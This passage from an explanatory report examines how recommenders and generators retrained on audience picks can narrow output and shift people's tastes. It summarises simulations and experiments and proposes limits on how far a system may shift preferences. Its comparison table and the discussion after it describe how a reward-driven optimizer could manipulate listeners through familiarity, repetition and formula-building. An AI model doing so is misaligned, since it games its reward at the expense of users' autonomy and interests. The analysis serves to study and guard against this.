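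Small advantages grow quickly in this loop, even if nobody's taste changes. Suppose half of a generator's songs are ballads and half are dance tracks, and the reference data have the same split. Users choose from large sets and are about 2.7 times as likely to pick any given dance track as any given ballad. The table shows the resulting share of dance tracks in the generator's output.

| Reference data in each round's training | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | Long run |
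|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Half | 61.6% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 67.5% |
| Nine-tenths | 52.3% | 52.5% | 52.5% | 52.5% |

Wei and colleagues proved a more general version of this result that includes changing tastes. Without reference data, the outcome depends on where the process starts, and one output can take over completely if it has a large enough head start in both the generator's output and the users' taste. With enough reference data, the process ends in the same place wherever it starts.

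The proof requires far more reference data than was needed in practice. At the setting the researchers used in their main experiments, it would allow less than one user-picked sample in every ten billion. The researchers trained an image generator for 20 rounds on picks by simulated users who initially favoured airplanes. Without real images as reference data, airplanes grew from about 10% of the images to more than 95%. When the users initially favoured cats, cats became dominant instead. When 90% of the training images in each round were real, all ten types of image stayed about equally common, whether the users initially favoured airplanes or cats.

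A text generator trained on news articles behaved similarly. When the simulated users favoured sports, sports articles made up more than 90% of its output by the tenth round. These experiments test the mathematics on real generators but not on real people.

The experiments also suggest that users' repeated picks were enough to narrow the output, and that changes in taste did little to cause the collapse. In the main experiments, users' taste moved only 1% of the way toward the average output each round. When the researchers raised this to 30%, airplanes took over more slowly, because users' taste initially moved toward output that was still varied.

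Neither the model nor any of its extensions includes satiation, where users tire of what they keep seeing. The researchers discuss an extension with a "saturating" response, but this only limits how far taste moves when it differs greatly from the output. If people grew bored with airplanes, they might start picking birds and ships, and later versions of the generator would produce more of them. The output could then cycle among types instead of settling on one.

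Developers can also choose reference data to protect particular kinds of work. In one experiment, the researchers wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the images, even though the users favoured airplanes. They achieved this with training data that was only one-third real images, almost all of them showing those four types.

### Audiences that click less

Listeners can also respond by using a service less. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who notice that recommendations are changing them and sometimes refuse to click. It represents a user's opinion, such as a political view or a preference between film genres, as a number from −1 to 1.

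In their main simulation, a click changes the opinion to

0.25 × original opinion + 0.20 × latest opinion + 0.55 × recommendation.

If the user doesn't click, the recommendation has no influence and their opinion moves back toward its original value. If a user's opinion starts at −1 and they click on every recommendation at +1, it reaches 0.10 after one click and eventually settles at 0.375. The researchers compared this user with two who resist.

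- One user clicks less and less until they stop altogether. Their opinion returns to −1, but they get nothing more from the platform.
- The other user cuts back only if their opinion is still more than 0.1 from the original at the end of a period. Under the rules of the simulation, they end up clicking on two of every eight recommendations.

The platform did best when the user always clicked and worst when the user eventually stopped clicking. The user who cut back only when necessary was best off in this simulation, which gave equal weight to enjoying the content and staying close to the original opinion. Users who care much more about enjoyment may do just as well by always clicking.

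Resistance like this could limit an optimizer, but it requires people to notice that their taste has changed, remember what it used to be and want it back. Many people who have acquired a taste for jazz are glad they did. In the model, people are assumed to return to their original opinion when they stop clicking, but in food experiments acquired tastes can last for years. A single click also moves the user more than halfway from one extreme to the other, which is unrealistically fast.

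A follow-up paper, *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025), added friends who influence one another. When the combined influence of recommendations and friends' opinions was strong enough, the resisting user's probability of clicking fell to zero. The user's opinion still drifted, because friends kept clicking and passed on the platform's influence. In a simulation with 100 users, 99 of whom always clicked, one user's resistance hardly changed the overall click rate, so resistance would restrain an optimizer only if many people took part.

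### Comparing the mechanisms

The table compares eight ways an optimizer could raise audience response. Its judgements about human evidence are based on the experiments in the earlier sections, not the simulations.

| Mechanism | Control needed | Delay before payoff | Natural limit | Human evidence | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using existing familiarity | Choice of works | None | Similar works compete, and people may tire of them | Good for known songs, weaker for new songs on a known formula | High response from the first play, and output that resembles past hits |
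| Repeating one work | How often people encounter it | Several exposures | Satiation, especially with close attention and many plays in a short time | Good for unfamiliar melodies, mixed for pictures | Response rises with the number of plays, then may fall |
| Building a taste for a formula | Many works with the same pattern | Unknown, perhaps months | Liking may stay with the works people know, or people may tire of the formula | Fair for letter strings, weak for music | New works on the formula gain, including works from other producers |
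| Pairing a formula with something pleasant | What accompanies the work | Up to about 20 pairings | Old associations, and people may need to notice the pairing | Good for simple new items, little for music | Liking changes when people's opinion of the partner changes |
| Rewarding people for using a service | Timing of rewards | Short | People can change their habits or limit their use | Good for behaviour, weak for liking | Use rises but ratings don't |
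| Teaching a difficult style | Order of works, guidance and willing listeners | Weeks to years | Many people give up or never enjoy it | Good for food, limited for music | People seek out new works in the style without prompting |
| Keeping people unsure of their own tastes | Which works people encounter together | Long | Trying each kind of work separately corrects mistakes | None, only a mathematical model | People are surprised by how much they like rarely recommended works |
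| Training a generator on audience picks | The training data | A few rounds | Reference data, and perhaps boredom | None from real audiences in this loop | Output narrows from one version to the next |

Existing familiarity is the easiest of these to exploit. Exploiting it takes the least control and raises the reward immediately, and there is good evidence that people tend to choose songs they know. An optimizer would probably learn to do this first, because even the simplest short-term reward favours it.

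Building a taste for a formula has the largest payoff in the worked example, but the evidence that it would work in music is weak. The genre-nudging experiment moved even willing listeners only slightly. An optimizer would have to give up plays for an unknown period for a gain that might never come. Reinforcement learning also has difficulty with delayed rewards, since it's hard to tell which of hundreds of earlier recommendations caused a play several months later.

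The effect of repeating one work is better supported by evidence and appears sooner. But people can tire of a song they hear too often, which gives an optimizer a reason to stop repeating it, or at least to spread out the plays. If the reward comes from plays alone, the optimizer may keep repeating the song after people have begun to like it less, because people sometimes choose familiar songs they are tired of.

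### Did the system build the taste or find it?

Many of the visible signs in the table are ambiguous. People may play more of a style after a service starts recommending it more, even if their taste hasn't changed. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that it's hard to tell whether a recommender has learned about its users, the users have changed, or the system has taught them to behave in ways that raise its reward.

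*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment on a large short-video platform that wanted people to go to bed earlier. For a randomly chosen group of users, the platform gave a higher ranking between 1 and 5 a.m. to videos of celebrities telling viewers to get some sleep. Late-night use in this group rose by 14.75%, and overall use rose by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

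Luo and colleagues argue that some users already liked celebrity videos before the campaign, rather than acquiring the taste from it. The recommender had rarely shown these users such videos, so it had little data showing that they liked them. The campaign supplied that data, and the recommender went on showing them related videos.

Random assignment makes it very likely that the campaign caused the increase. It is less certain that the campaign did so by changing the recommender. The researchers support this explanation with changes in what the recommender showed and with differences between users who had previously seen many or few celebrity videos, but the extra videos could also have made some people like celebrities more. Showing both groups the same selection of videos could help separate the two explanations. The groups should respond alike if only the recommender had changed, but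 the group that saw the campaign should respond more to the celebrities if it had changed people's taste.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a similar way to track preferences that nobody can observe directly, by comparing what people choose in a fixed situation at different times. It also proposes limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences, in a single step and in total.

In the worked example, the first play of F moves the listener's taste by 0.09, measured as the straight-line distance between the old taste and the new one. Ten plays move it by 0.56. A limit of 0.25 on the total change would allow three plays of F but not a fourth. The same limit would apply to a listener who had asked for help learning to enjoy opera and to one the system was steering toward its most profitable formula.
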